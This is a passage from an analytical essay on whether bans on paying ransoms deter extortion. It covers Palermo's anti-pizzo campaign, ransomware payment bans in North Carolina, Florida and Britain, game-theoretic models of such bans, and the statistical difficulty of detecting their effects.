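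It is even harder to tell whether the campaign reduced extortion across the city. The number of businesses that report extortion is a poor measure because it rises when owners become braver as well as when the Mafia makes more demands. Addiopizzo's members are a small minority of Palermo's businesses, so if they paid less, the total could barely change, or the Mafia could make up the money by demanding more from others.

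Arrests in the same years make the campaign's effect even harder to isolate. In April 2006 police caught Bernardo Provenzano, the head of the Sicilian Mafia, after he had spent 43 years in hiding. In September 2007 the main business association in Sicily said it would expel members who paid. That November police arrested Salvatore Lo Piccolo, the most powerful boss in Palermo, and found records of which business owners had been paying, which prosecutors could then use to question them. These developments probably reinforced one another, since arrests made it safer to refuse to pay, and owners willing to testify made arrests and convictions easier.

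Police operations in Palermo since 2018 have shown that the pizzo has survived all of this. The money helps support the families of imprisoned Mafia members, but regular payments also create business connections and show who controls a neighbourhood. A clan may therefore accept a small sum, or make a shop buy from a particular supplier, to avoid an open refusal.

Some of the extortion also falls on people the original campaign did not reach. In May 2016 police arrested ten people accused of extorting and intimidating shopkeepers, mostly Bangladeshi, around Via Maqueda in central Palermo. The shopkeepers had suffered this for years before a group of them went to the police together, with Addiopizzo's help.

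## Bans on paying ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs, like Somali pirates, attack whoever is poorly defended and work from places that the victims' police can't easily reach. Most of the gangs that attack Britain operate from Russia, according to the Cabinet Office press release *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Because the gangs are hard to catch, several governments have tried to stop victims from paying.

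An attack usually begins with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in outdated software. The intruders move through the victim's network, copy valuable files, encrypt the originals and leave a note demanding cryptocurrency. They often rent the ransomware from another group for a share of the ransom, an arrangement called ransomware as a service.

Ransomware gangs usually threaten both to withhold the key that unlocks the victim's files and to publish copies of them. A victim with good backups can ignore the first threat, but backups don't prevent publication. Paying doesn't help much either, because the victim can't check that the gang has deleted its copies. Even when nobody pays, gangs can profit by selling the stolen files or using them for fraud, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), a study of possible British laws.

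In December 2024, an intruder stole student and teacher records from PowerSchool, an American company that supplies software to schools. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete them. In May 2025, someone used the same records to demand money from school districts, including several in North Carolina, where the law forbids schools to pay.

### What the laws require

North Carolina was the first American state to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, and Florida followed a few months later, in 2022. The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022) describes both laws. North Carolina's law covers state agencies, the state university, cities, counties, schools and community colleges. These bodies may not pay or communicate with the attackers, and they must notify the state's information technology department immediately. Rob Main,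 the state's chief risk officer, said there were no exceptions. A task force that includes the National Guard helps victims recover.

North Carolina's rule against communication goes further than a no-concessions policy, which allows a government to talk to the criminals. Negotiators sometimes contact a gang only to gain time or find out what it has stolen, and the state's public bodies can no longer do so.

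Florida's state agencies, counties and municipalities may not pay or "otherwise comply with a ransom demand", and they must report an attack within 12 hours. In 2022 The Record found that only North Carolina and Florida explicitly banned payment. Similar bills had stalled or failed in New York, Pennsylvania and Arizona. Some lists of state bans also include Tennessee, but The Record described only a reporting duty there.

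Britain's plan is much larger. In the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (July 2025), ministers supported a ban for all public bodies and for operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The Home Office had estimated that this would cover about 12,500 public bodies and 27,000 infrastructure operators, though the second figure was simply one per cent of all private organisations. Other victims would have had to tell the government before paying. Officials could then have blocked payments that went to sanctioned criminals or broke terrorist financing law, but otherwise the victim would have decided whether to pay.

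None of this was law by early December 2026. On 3 December the government confirmed the ban and said it would go into a National Security Bill, but it had dropped the duty to give notice before paying (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Medium and large organisations will instead have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. They will also have to disclose any payment, but only after making it, when officials can no longer stop it.

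Australia has no general ban on ransom payments but requires some victims to report them. Since May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure have had to tell the government within 72 hours about any ransom they pay. A 2022 US federal law calls for critical infrastructure companies to report payments within 24 hours, according to IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?*, but the duty depended on detailed regulations that took years to write. Reporting alone probably deters nobody. Its main use is to give police and researchers data they have lacked.

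Sanctions already work as a partial ransom ban. American and British victims in any sector cannot legally pay a gang whose members are under sanctions. But enforcement has been light. Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

### Did attacks fall in North Carolina and Florida?

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study of either state's ban, or a reliable public count of attacks on its public bodies before and after. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist, told The Record in 2022 that he was surprised not to have seen more attacks on North Carolina, because he thought gangs might take the ban as a challenge, but this was an impression from the ban's first months. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub attacked Florida's Department of Health and published about 100 gigabytes of its data when the state did not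 pay. Florida's ban didn't stop every attack, but it could have prevented some.

A good study would compare public bodies in the two states with similar bodies elsewhere, over several years before and after the bans. It would also track private firms in the same states, which face many of the same gangs, to see whether attacks shifted to them. There may be too few attacks to detect an effect. Suppose a state's public bodies suffer ten attacks a year and a ban prevents a fifth of them. The expected totals are 20 for the two years before the ban and 16 for the two years after, but chance alone would typically make two such totals differ by about six.

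Both states introduced reporting requirements along with their bans, so recorded attacks could rise even if actual attacks fell. The bans may also have changed victims' behaviour very little. Liska's data suggested that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, partly because they usually have to account for payments to regulators.

Britain's ban should be easier to study because it will cover far more organisations. British organisations have also had to report many breaches of personal data since 2018, so researchers will have some figures from before the ban. The Home Office says it will monitor displacement. The hope that the ban will make the organisations it covers less attractive to attackers "remains untested", according to Mondaq's legal commentary *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*.

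Seventy-two per cent of respondents to the public consultation supported the ban, and 60 per cent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers. The survey can't settle whether it would, because only about 230 people and organisations answered, and they chose to take part.

### Why gangs may not notice

A gang that scans the internet for vulnerable computers doesn't know whose network it will get into, much as kidnappers who seize a Westerner may not know the victim's nationality until later. If public bodies in North Carolina and Florida make up one in 200 of the gang's victims, and their payment rate falls from 20 per cent to zero, the average chance of payment across all victims falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for any gang to notice.

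The intruders find out whose network they are in before they encrypt anything. But by then they have already done much of the work, and finishing the attack takes little more. Even a small chance that a county will break the law by paying may make finishing worthwhile, and they can still sell the data.

Some gangs choose their victims more carefully, buying access to networks from other criminals, who often advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue. A buyer who knows about a ban can choose a different victim. A national ban is easier to learn about than a state law, but the British government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators its ban covers, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin's news organisation asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying.

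The Home Office thinks attacks are unlikely to move to organisations outside the ban, because attackers are mostly opportunistic. But if attackers don't choose victims by sector, the ban gives the sectors it covers no special protection. It could still make ransomware less profitable overall, which would benefit everyone.

Brett Callow, then at the security company Emsisoft, told The Record that gangs would keep attacking states with bans to discourage other states from copying the law. This would be rational if a single gang controlled the whole business. But with many competing gangs, each would lose money by attacking victims who don't pay, while its rivals would get most of the benefit of discouraging new bans.

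The evidence is better that gangs notice rules that name them. After the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, the group changed the ransomware it used several times. Security researchers concluded that it was hiding its identity so that victims would still pay. The sanctions therefore seem to have changed how the group operated without stopping its extortion.

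### Fewer victims pay, but attacks have increased

A much smaller share of victims now pay, even without a general ban. This decline should test whether falling payment deters attacks on a far larger scale than two state laws can.

The best-known payment rates come from Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs on victims' behalf. In early 2019, 85 per cent of the victims it handled paid. The rate was 29 per cent in late 2023, 25 per cent in late 2024 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Among victims who faced only a threat to publish data, 19 per cent paid in that quarter.

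*Showing the Receipts* (2024) cites industry estimates that ransomware payments totaled $220 million in 2019 and over $1 billion in 2023. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, later estimated totals of about $890 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025.

Attacks went up as payments fell. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for brain-computer devices, cites more than 4,700 confirmed attacks in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 50 per cent more than a year earlier.

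These companies sell services against ransomware, so they benefit when people worry about it. Their unrepresentative samples may be a bigger problem. A victim with excellent backups may never call a negotiator, which would make Coveware's payment rates too high. Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has linked to gangs, so it usually raises its totals later. Its first figure for 2024 was about $814 million. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because the largest public collection of payment addresses covers only about $100 million in payments.

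Surveys also disagree about how often victims pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) cites one in which 70 per cent of executives at affected companies said they had paid, and another in which 96 per cent of victims had not paid.

If the trends are roughly right, the share of victims who paid fell by nearly three quarters between early 2019 and late 2025, yet total payments almost quadrupled. For both to be true, the number of attacks multiplied by the average payment must have grown about 14-fold, so gangs attacked more victims, demanded more from each, or both.

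The intruders could keep making money even if most victims refused to pay. Suppose an attack costs them $20,000 and they keep $320,000 of an average ransom after paying for the software. They break even if one victim in 16 pays, or about 6 per cent. A fall in the payment rate from 85 to 23 per cent cuts their average profit per attack from $252,000 to about $54,000, so under the expected-gain formula the threat is still worthwhile.

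But attacks might have increased even more if the payment rate hadn't fallen, so the increase doesn't prove that falling payment fails to deter gangs. An increase in weaker attacks could also itself lower the payment rate, since more victims will refuse to pay if gangs turn to smaller companies or steal data without encrypting it. A gang may also attack more often because each attack brings in less, at least until it gives up.

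British figures are a reminder to be careful with short periods. The Home Office gives quarterly counts of ransomware incidents that organisations reported to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law:

| Year | Incidents, January–September | Incidents, whole year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 128 | 158 |
| 2020 | 305 | 447 |
| 2021 | 534 | 723 |
| 2022 | 607 | 739 |
| 2023 | 895 | 1,253 |
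| 2024 | 600 | – |

Incidents fell by a third between the first nine months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, and global payments fell by about the same proportion in 2024. The whole drop in incidents comes from the second quarter, so it is weaker evidence of deterrence than it appears. Without that quarter, the totals are 384 for 2023 and 383 for 2024. One breach at a supplier can produce dozens of reports from its customers, and the March 2023 attack on the outsourcing company Capita probably explains part of the peak of 511 in the second quarter of 2023.

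Police action may also explain why payments fell in 2024. That February, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang, and many of the criminals who rented its software earned nothing afterwards. Other possible causes are better backups and a growing belief that gangs don't keep their promises.

### When the models favour a ban

Laszka and colleagues built what they believed was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware. They studied backups, but their model also shows one way a ban could help.

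Each organisation first chooses its backup effort, b, while the gang simultaneously chooses its effort, a, and its ransom, r. With a single group of targets, each organisation then becomes a victim with probability V = a/(D + a), where D measures how difficult attacks are. A victim that refuses to pay loses L/b, so more frequent backups reduce the loss. The victim pays if r is no more than L/b.

An organisation that intends to pay the ransom has no reason to make extra backups against ransomware, so it makes only enough to protect itself from ordinary computer failures. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of backup effort costs 1, ordinary failures cost 100/b, L is 1,500, V is 0.2 and r is 90.

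| Plan | Backup effort | Cost of backups | Ordinary failures | Expected cost of ransomware | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak backups, pay if attacked | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 38 |
| Strong backups, refuse if attacked | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |

Paying ransoms is slightly cheaper than keeping strong backups, so each organisation keeps weak ones, and the gang expects to collect 18 from each. If everyone obeyed a ban, strong backups would become the better choice. The ban would cost each organisation an extra 2 while the attacks continued, but the gang would earn nothing. If the gang then gave up, each organisation could return to weak backups, and its total cost would fall to 20.

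This result assumes the gang has no other reward. A gang can still extort a victim who has backups by threatening to publish stolen files, and Laszka and colleagues acknowledge that backups don't deter data theft.

Their game has only one round of attacks, but Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, model two firms over an unlimited number of periods. Each payment makes later attacks on both firms more likely: the chance of an attack on each firm is β if neither paid in the previous period, β(1 + α) if one did, and β(1 + 2α) if both did. A victim either pays a ransom, r, or refuses and loses a larger amount, c. A cost in the next period counts as δ times the same cost now, where δ is slightly below 1.

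Let k = αβδ, which measures how much one payment adds to the risk in the next period. Dey and Lahiri's results then come down to three limits on the cost of refusing:

- Neither firm pays if c is below r/(1 − k).
- Both firms pay if c is above r(1 − k)/(1 − 2k). Between these two limits, one pays and the other refuses.
- A ban makes the firms worse off in total if c is above r/(1 − 2k).

For example, if r is 100, β is 0.1, α is 2 and δ is 0.9, then k is 0.18. With these values, the chance of attack is 10 per cent after no payments, 30 per cent after one and 50 per cent after two.

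| Cost of refusing | What happens without a ban | Effect of a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100–122 | Neither firm pays | None |
| 122–128 | One firm pays | The payer loses, but the total cost falls |
| 128–156 | Both firms pay | Both firms gain |
| Over 156 | Both firms pay | Both firms lose |

If refusing costs 140, each firm's expected cost over all future periods is 141 when both pay and 126 under a ban. Both would like to refuse, but neither can rely on the other to do the same. If refusing costs 300, the ban raises each firm's expected cost from 141 to 270.

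Dey and Lahiri think the range in which a ban helps is narrow and that a government would struggle to tell whether a firm falls within it. They prefer taxes on payment and help for firms that refuse. But their model has only two firms, so each suffers half of the extra risk its payment creates, which makes the range look narrower than it is. The supplement to their 2025 paper, *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*, has formulas for larger groups. With 100 firms and the same total effect of payments on risk, a ban helps when refusing costs between about 100.4 and 156. Hardly any firm would then find it in its own interest to refuse, which strengthens the case for a ban.

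The upper limit depends heavily on α, the effect of payments on later attacks. If α is 0.5 instead of 2, a ban does harm once refusing costs more than 110. Nobody has measured α, and it can't be inferred from the trends in payments and attacks. In the model, attacks continue at the basic rate even if nobody ever pays, so a ban can't eliminate them.

In the 2025 paper, the gang can adjust its ransom demands, which may defeat taxes and subsidies, as explained in the first section. A ban also costs victims less if the gang knows what each would lose by refusing, because it then demands nearly that much and paying saves the victim little. In the example, the gang would set the ransom so that refusing costs about 1.28 times as much as paying, which is within the range where a ban helps.

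If gangs instead ask everyone for the same amount, some victims can avoid enormous losses by paying a modest ransom. A general ban would hurt these victims badly, and the supplement suggests exempting them.

### Hospitals and other essential services

Hospitals are the obvious candidates for an exemption. What a gang can demand depends on what the hospital can afford, but refusing to pay may cause harm to patients that outweighs any ransom. Even a calculating gang would therefore demand much less than the total harm from refusing.

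In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. The Home Office says two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis did not pay the ransom, although no ban applied to it.

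Paying might not have spared those patients. When a gang attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, the government refused to pay, but the gang handed over the decryption key for free within a week. The service still took until September to unlock all its servers. The American company Change Healthcare reportedly paid $22 million in early 2024, but pharmacies and hospitals had problems for months, and another gang soon demanded money for the same data. A working key can speed up recovery, but staff still have to remove the intruders and check or rebuild the systems.

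Companies' average costs also suggest that paying may save less than victims expect. In industry research cited by the Home Office, victims who paid in 2023 had average costs of $5.06 million, not counting the ransom, compared with $5.17 million for those who refused. But victims with the worst damage may be more likely to pay, so the figures may understate what paying saves. Some refusals have been very expensive. According to Dey and Lahiri, Atlanta refused to pay $51,000 in 2018 and spent $17 million rebuilding its systems, although some of that money may have bought improvements the city needed anyway.

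Respondents to the British consultation were almost evenly split on exemptions, with 43 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against. Supporters mostly wanted them for threats to life, national security or critical services. Pennsylvania's proposed ban on payments by public bodies would not have applied if the governor declared a disaster. The British announcement of December 2026 explicitly includes hospitals and mentions no exemptions.

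An exemption for threats to life would give gangs a reason to make such threats. A gang might stop a hospital's blood tests, for example, because locking only its billing system would earn nothing. A secret exemption might avoid this until the first hospital used it. But gangs may not believe that a ban without exemptions would hold. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports a warning that attackers might test a new ban by targeting the organisations under most pressure to break it. They would lose little by trying, and a single payment would show others that victims might still pay.

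More money for backups and recovery would make refusing to pay less dangerous, with or without an exemption. Liska called the American state bans "all stick and no carrot" because they forbid payment without giving small towns the means to defend themselves. The British government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, many of which the ban won't cover.

The Home Office estimates the net cost of the targeted ban at £2.1 million over ten years, nearly all of it for administration. This doesn't help to settle the question, because the estimate gives no figure for the two most important factors, the attacks prevented and the extra cost of recovering without paying.

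### Secret payments

Victims can break a payment ban more easily than Italian families could evade an asset freeze, because a company under attack still controls its money. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Bryan Vorndran of the FBI opposed a ban. According to Lawfare, he said that 25 to 35 per cent of cyber incidents already went unreported and that a ban would raise that share. Criminals could also blackmail victims who had paid illegally.

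Liska described how a ban might give a gang a second threat. A school might pay the ransom through a company that helps it recover, and the school's accounts would show only that company's monthly fee. The gang would have a record of the negotiation and the transfer, so it could demand more money to keep quiet about the payment.

Sometimes even the victim doesn't know that a ransom was paid. Dey and Lahiri mention Proven Data Recovery, an American firm that told customers it could unlock their files with its own technology but secretly paid the attackers and charged a premium.

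The Home Office expects reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse illegal transactions. That would stop some victims from paying, especially public bodies with auditors, but others could use a less reputable broker or a foreign subsidiary. Organisations that rarely paid before the ban will probably comply most.

### Insurers and firms outside the ban

Cyber insurance can make paying easier. Lake City, Florida, paid a gang about $500,000 in 2019, before the state's ban, and its insurance covered all but $10,000. An insurer that must cover either the ransom or the recovery will usually prefer the cheaper option, and it bears little of the cost of later attacks on other insurers' clients.

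Kidnap insurers have a similar problem but control it by sharing information and keeping policies secret. Secrecy is harder with ransomware because intruders on a company's network can look for its policy and see how much it covers. A study of attacks reported to the Dutch police found that insured victims paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones. Insurance may not explain the whole difference, because insured companies may be richer or have more to lose.

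Insurers can also help victims refuse to pay by requiring good backups before they sell a policy. New York state senator Diane Savino told The Record that some insurers had stopped paying claims because so many public bodies had poor security. Under a ban, insurers could still pay for specialists, new equipment and lost income, which would make obeying the law less costly.

Private companies outside a ban may face more attacks if gangs learn to avoid the sectors it covers. The Home Office accepts this but argues that the ban would still be worthwhile, since an attack on a shop does less damage than one on a power station. That is reasonable if the number of attacks stays the same. But private companies are more likely to pay than public bodies, so gangs that switch targets could earn as much as before.

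The hardest decision about the ban's scope is whether to include suppliers. Sixty-two per cent of consultation respondents wanted it to cover companies that supply public bodies and infrastructure operators. If the ban excludes them, a gang can attack a hospital's laboratory or a school's software company and still collect a ransom, but including them would extend the ban to thousands of small firms that may not survive an attack without paying.

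## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ in who had to refuse, from every family and firm in Colombia to nobody at all off Somalia.

| Case | Who had to refuse | Could anyone enforce it? | Did threateners know? | Other rewards | Risk of capture | Number of threats | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, 1991 law | The victim's household and outside helpers | Partly; relatives who paid went unpunished | Yes | Intimidation, distracting the police | Rising | Kept falling, as before the law | No clear change in death rate |
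| Colombia, 1993 ban | Families, firms, officials | Hardly; a court struck down or limited much of it within a year | Probably, but it looked temporary | Guerrillas' war aims | Low | Below early 1992, above mid-1992 | No good figures |
| Nigeria, 2022 bill | Unclear | No well-known convictions of families | Doubtful | Few for bandits | Low | Doubled, then fell by over a third | Ransoms kept rising |
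| Uruguay, 1970–72 | The government | Yes | Yes | Publicity, political crisis | Low, then very high | Continued until the army crushed the group | Captors killed one of four foreigners |
| United States and Britain since 2001 | Both governments, and British families if terrorists might get the money | Mostly | Often not whom they were seizing | Publicity, revenge | Low | Studies disagree | Jihadists killed far more of them than of other Westerners |
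| North Carolina and Florida | Public bodies | Fairly well, through public accounts | Often not | Stolen data | Very low | Unknown | Unknown |
| Somali piracy, 2008–12 | Nobody | – | – | Few | Rose sharply | Collapsed | Longer captivity |
| Palermo since 2004 | Businesses that promised publicly | Through customers and publicity | Yes | Control of the neighbourhood | Rose | Few attacks on members; city total unknown | A state fund repaid damage |

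Threats clearly fell in Italy, Uruguay and Somalia, and the risk of capture was rising in all three. Threats never fell after a refusal in these cases unless policing also became stronger. But they did fall where payment was still allowed. Somali piracy collapsed while shipowners were still paying, and kidnapping in Colombia fell steeply after 2002 while families could legally pay. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but they are a reason to be cautious about crediting refusal alone.

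### What a refusal seems to need

Outcomes seem to depend on five things: whether the refusal covers everyone who might pay, whether kidnappers and extortionists believe it, how much they gain besides payment, how easily they can find other victims, and how likely the police are to catch them. For each of these factors, at least one case fits poorly.

A refusal removes the ransom only if nobody else will pay for the same victim. Calabria in 1992 and 1993 is the best example, because kidnappers there apparently expected the state to pay when families could not. Similarly, when the American government refuses to pay, a family may still do so. Of the 356 Americans Jenkins counts as kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, 118 were taken by unknown groups. He thinks most of these groups were criminal gangs that didn't care whether the government or a family paid. Palermo fits this pattern least well,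 since only a small minority of businesses refused to pay and they still seem to have gained some protection.

West Germany offers the best evidence that kidnappers' expectations of concessions matter. In 1975 its government released prisoners to free a politician kidnapped in Berlin. Jenkins thinks the kidnappers' success may have encouraged the Red Army Faction, another left-wing group, to kidnap the head of the employers' federation in 1977 and demand its leaders' release. Palestinian allies hijacked a Lufthansa airliner in support. This time the government refused, and commandos freed the passengers in Mogadishu. Three of the imprisoned leaders killed themselves, and the kidnappers murdered their hostage.

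German groups carried out no further kidnappings. The government's refusals had presumably become more credible once it had shown it would let a prominent man die. But Jenkins links the group's decline to its leaders' deaths, which came within hours of the rescue, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the government's firmness. In Uruguay, by contrast, President Pacheco refused concessions even with Dan Mitrione's life at stake, and the Tupamaros still kidnapped the British ambassador five months later.

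Some kidnappers gain a good deal even when nobody pays. Jihadists who filmed the killing of American hostages got publicity that refusing to pay could not prevent. The ’Ndrangheta is a less clear example. Barbieri and Mete list several benefits it got from kidnapping besides ransom: a reputation that made other people quicker to pay protection money, less police attention to drug trafficking, and an open channel to state officials. The clans gave up kidnapping anyway, perhaps because these benefits were small or because they had easier ways to get them.

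The clearest example of switching targets is in Argentina, where guerrillas turned to company executives when the government would not concede. By the same reasoning, jihadists should have left Americans and Britons alone and taken more hostages from European countries whose governments paid. The totals show no clear sign of this, probably because kidnappers often learned a hostage's nationality only after the abduction.

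It is unclear whether ransomware gangs have moved toward smaller or larger victims. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same Chainalysis report on 2025. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, described a turn to smaller victims after large organisations refused to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* described gangs concentrating on larger ones, and gave the median payment as $59,565, up from $12,738 in 2024. The higher median fits a move to larger victims better, but it could also rise if gangs attacked more small businesses and those businesses stopped paying.

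A higher chance of capture has the strongest support as an explanation for falls in kidnapping, and Colombia after 2002 is the best case. InSight Crime's *Behind Colombia's Dramatic Fall in Kidnappings* credits the return of troops to the main roads, as well as bombing raids that kept the guerrillas moving and made it hard for them to take hostages along. Some critics doubt the official figures, although in 2008 Colombia began to classify a type of taxi robbery as kidnapping, which should have pushed the figures up.

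Italy in the 1970s and 1980s is the worst fit for the pattern that kidnapping and extortion last where offenders are unlikely to be convicted. Few Somali pirates or ransomware gangs have faced as high a risk of conviction as Italian kidnappers did, yet kidnapping remained a large business in Italy for over a decade.

### Laws that arrive at the peak

Governments usually act against a crime after an unusually bad year, and ordinary years tend to follow bad ones. Suppose a country averages eight kidnappings a year and the true risk never changes. By chance, about one year in nine will have 12 or more. If parliament passes a ransom ban after each such year, the bad years will average about 13 kidnappings and the years after them eight. Kidnapping will seem to fall by nearly 40 per cent after every ban, even though the bans have no effect.

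North Carolina's ban followed a sharp increase in attacks on state and local governments since 2019, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*. Britain is acting after what the Cabinet Office calls a record year, in which cyber attacks affected 43 per cent of companies. Attack rates can drop quickly from such levels without a ban, so a drop that follows a ban might have happened anyway. *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (Mahendru, 2024) reports that 34 per cent of the state and local government organisations surveyed had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year, about half the share of the year before.

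Italy's law came long after the peak in kidnappings but close to the peak in public attention. Barbieri and Mete attribute some of this attention to competition between private and state television, which turned kidnappings into emotional spectacles. After kidnappers took a young boy, Marco Fiora, in 1987, about ten thousand people demonstrated in Turin for his release. Kidnapping had drawn less attention in the 1970s because there was so much other violence. Since kidnappings were already falling when the law passed, low numbers would be expected afterward even if the law had no effect.

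### Hidden payments and bundled policies

Secret payments can mislead researchers in either direction. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings a year both before and after a ban. If 30 families respond to the ban by hiding the kidnapping so that they can pay, the police record only 70, and the ban seems to have prevented 30. If those families report the kidnapping but hide the payment, the police record 100 kidnappings and no ransoms. Refusing to pay then appears not to deter kidnappers, even though 30 of the families paid.

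Outsiders seldom find out which of these is happening. One exception came in 2026, when someone leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that steals data and threatens to publish it. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret. No ban applied to most private companies, so fear of embarrassment was apparently enough to make them hide a payment, and a ban would add fear of prosecution.

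Some recorded kidnappings may have been staged. Jenkins says the Italian restrictions on ransoms were also aimed at wealthy families who faked kidnappings to get round taxes and currency controls. If the restrictions stopped this, they would have reduced the number of recorded kidnappings without preventing any real ones.

Policies also tend to change together. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* explains that embassy takeovers declined as governments fortified the buildings and became less willing to concede, which strengthened the belief that refusing concessions worked. But the fortification alone could have caused the decline.

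Future researchers will face the same problem with Britain's upcoming ransom ban, which will come with new reporting duties. Britain's Budget also set aside £154 million for cyber defences, so if attacks on hospitals fall, better defences may be the reason.

Differences between state laws could help researchers measure the effect of ransom bans. According to StateScoop, North Carolina's ban covers educational institutions and Florida's does not. A researcher could compare attacks on schools in the two states before and after the bans, using attacks on city governments, which both bans cover, to account for other differences between the states. This would be more informative than comparing either state with its own past, provided schools in both states reported attacks in the same way and there were enough attacks to compare.

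### How large a change must be before anyone can see it

Often there are too few cases. Jenkins's figures average about eight kidnappings of Americans a year, ranging from one to 19. If a government whose citizens suffer eight kidnappings a year adopts a no-concessions policy, a researcher comparing the five years before the change with the five years after would have 40 kidnappings in the first period.

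If kidnappings happen independently of one another, chance typically moves a total of 40 up or down by about √40, or six. A simple test calls the fall real at the 5 per cent level if

(before − after) / √(before + after) > 1.96.

The 5 per cent level means that if the policy had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. With 40 kidnappings before the policy, the total afterwards has to fall by 40 per cent, to 24, for the change to be significant, which gives 16/√64, or 2. A fall to 25 gives 1.86, which the researcher has to report as no significant change.

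A policy that prevented a quarter of all kidnappings would be valuable, but the test would detect its effect only about one time in five. A researcher would need about 27 years of data on each side of the policy change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Few kidnapping groups last that long, let alone stay the same. A study of rare kidnappings that finds no significant effect has therefore usually ruled out only a very large one.

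The problem is worse when victims are taken in groups. If kidnappers always take people in pairs, 40 victims amount to only 20 separate events, and the total has to fall to 18 instead of 24 for the drop to be distinguishable from chance. Real groups can be much larger. Jenkins points out that 77 of the Turks in Loertscher and Milton's list of Western hostages came from two incidents, and 22 of the Italians from one. Counting incidents instead of people leaves even fewer cases, and incidents also come in waves.

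A change in kidnappings may pass the test even if policy had nothing to do with it. Jenkins's figures include 118 kidnappings of Americans in the 1990s, even with 1993 missing, and 48 in the 2000s. The test gives 5.4, far above the threshold, but the United States had the same declared policy in both decades. If it had announced that policy in 2000, the drop would have looked like evidence that refusing concessions prevented more than half of kidnappings of Americans.

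Brandt and colleagues found a lower rate of concessions after 2001, which suggests that American practice may have become firmer. But in the 1990s Colombia had the most kidnappings of Americans, followed by Guatemala, Mexico and Brazil, and the kidnappers mainly wanted cash. In the following decade, most terrorist kidnappings of Americans took place in Iraq and Afghanistan. This change in where Americans were kidnapped, and by whom, probably explains the fall better than anything their government said about concessions.

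### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about ransom often treat three separate claims as one: that concessions encourage threats, that refusal deters them, and that a legal ban makes people refuse. A ban can work through refusal only if people obey it and their refusal deters threats. Much of the evidence people cite for bans is about what happens after someone pays, not about either of these conditions.

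The evidence that concessions encourage threats is moderately good. Brazil's growing prisoner releases, Israel's exchanges and the statistical work by Brandt and colleagues all support this, though they concern different groups and periods. Ransoms also give kidnappers money to expand. Colombia Reports cites prosecutors who say the FARC received over $2 billion in ransoms over the decades, and says this money financed much of the group's expansion in the 1990s.

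The size of the effect is much less certain, and violence can increase after a concession for other reasons. Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, proposes a model in which only moderate terrorists accept a government's concessions, leaving extremists in control of a more militant organisation. The model applies better to peace offers than to ransoms, since a ransom gives moderates no particular reason to leave. But it suggests that a rise in violence after a political concession is not necessarily proof that terrorists have learned to ask for more.

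The evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers is weak, and the harm done by concessions doesn't make it stronger. For example, a group that has already bought weapons with ransom money keeps them when the next family refuses to pay.

Ransomware is the largest test. Chainalysis estimates that 78.9 per cent of victims paid in 2022, 62.8 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025 and have continued to rise. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

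These counts are weaker evidence against deterrence than they appear, because they depend heavily on victims whom the gangs name in public, and gangs mostly name victims who have not paid. If gangs named everyone who refused and nobody else, a fall in the payment rate from 62.8 to 28 per cent would raise the number of victims named per 100 attacks from 37 to 72, almost doubling the public count without any additional attacks. The actual count rose by only half in 2025, so the number of attacks could have fallen.

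The payment rates are uncertain too. Coveware put the rate among its own clients at 25 per cent in late 2024, while Chainalysis's figure for the whole year was more than twice as high. Because the companies that track ransomware disagree about when most victims stopped paying, researchers can hardly tell whether attacks changed in response.

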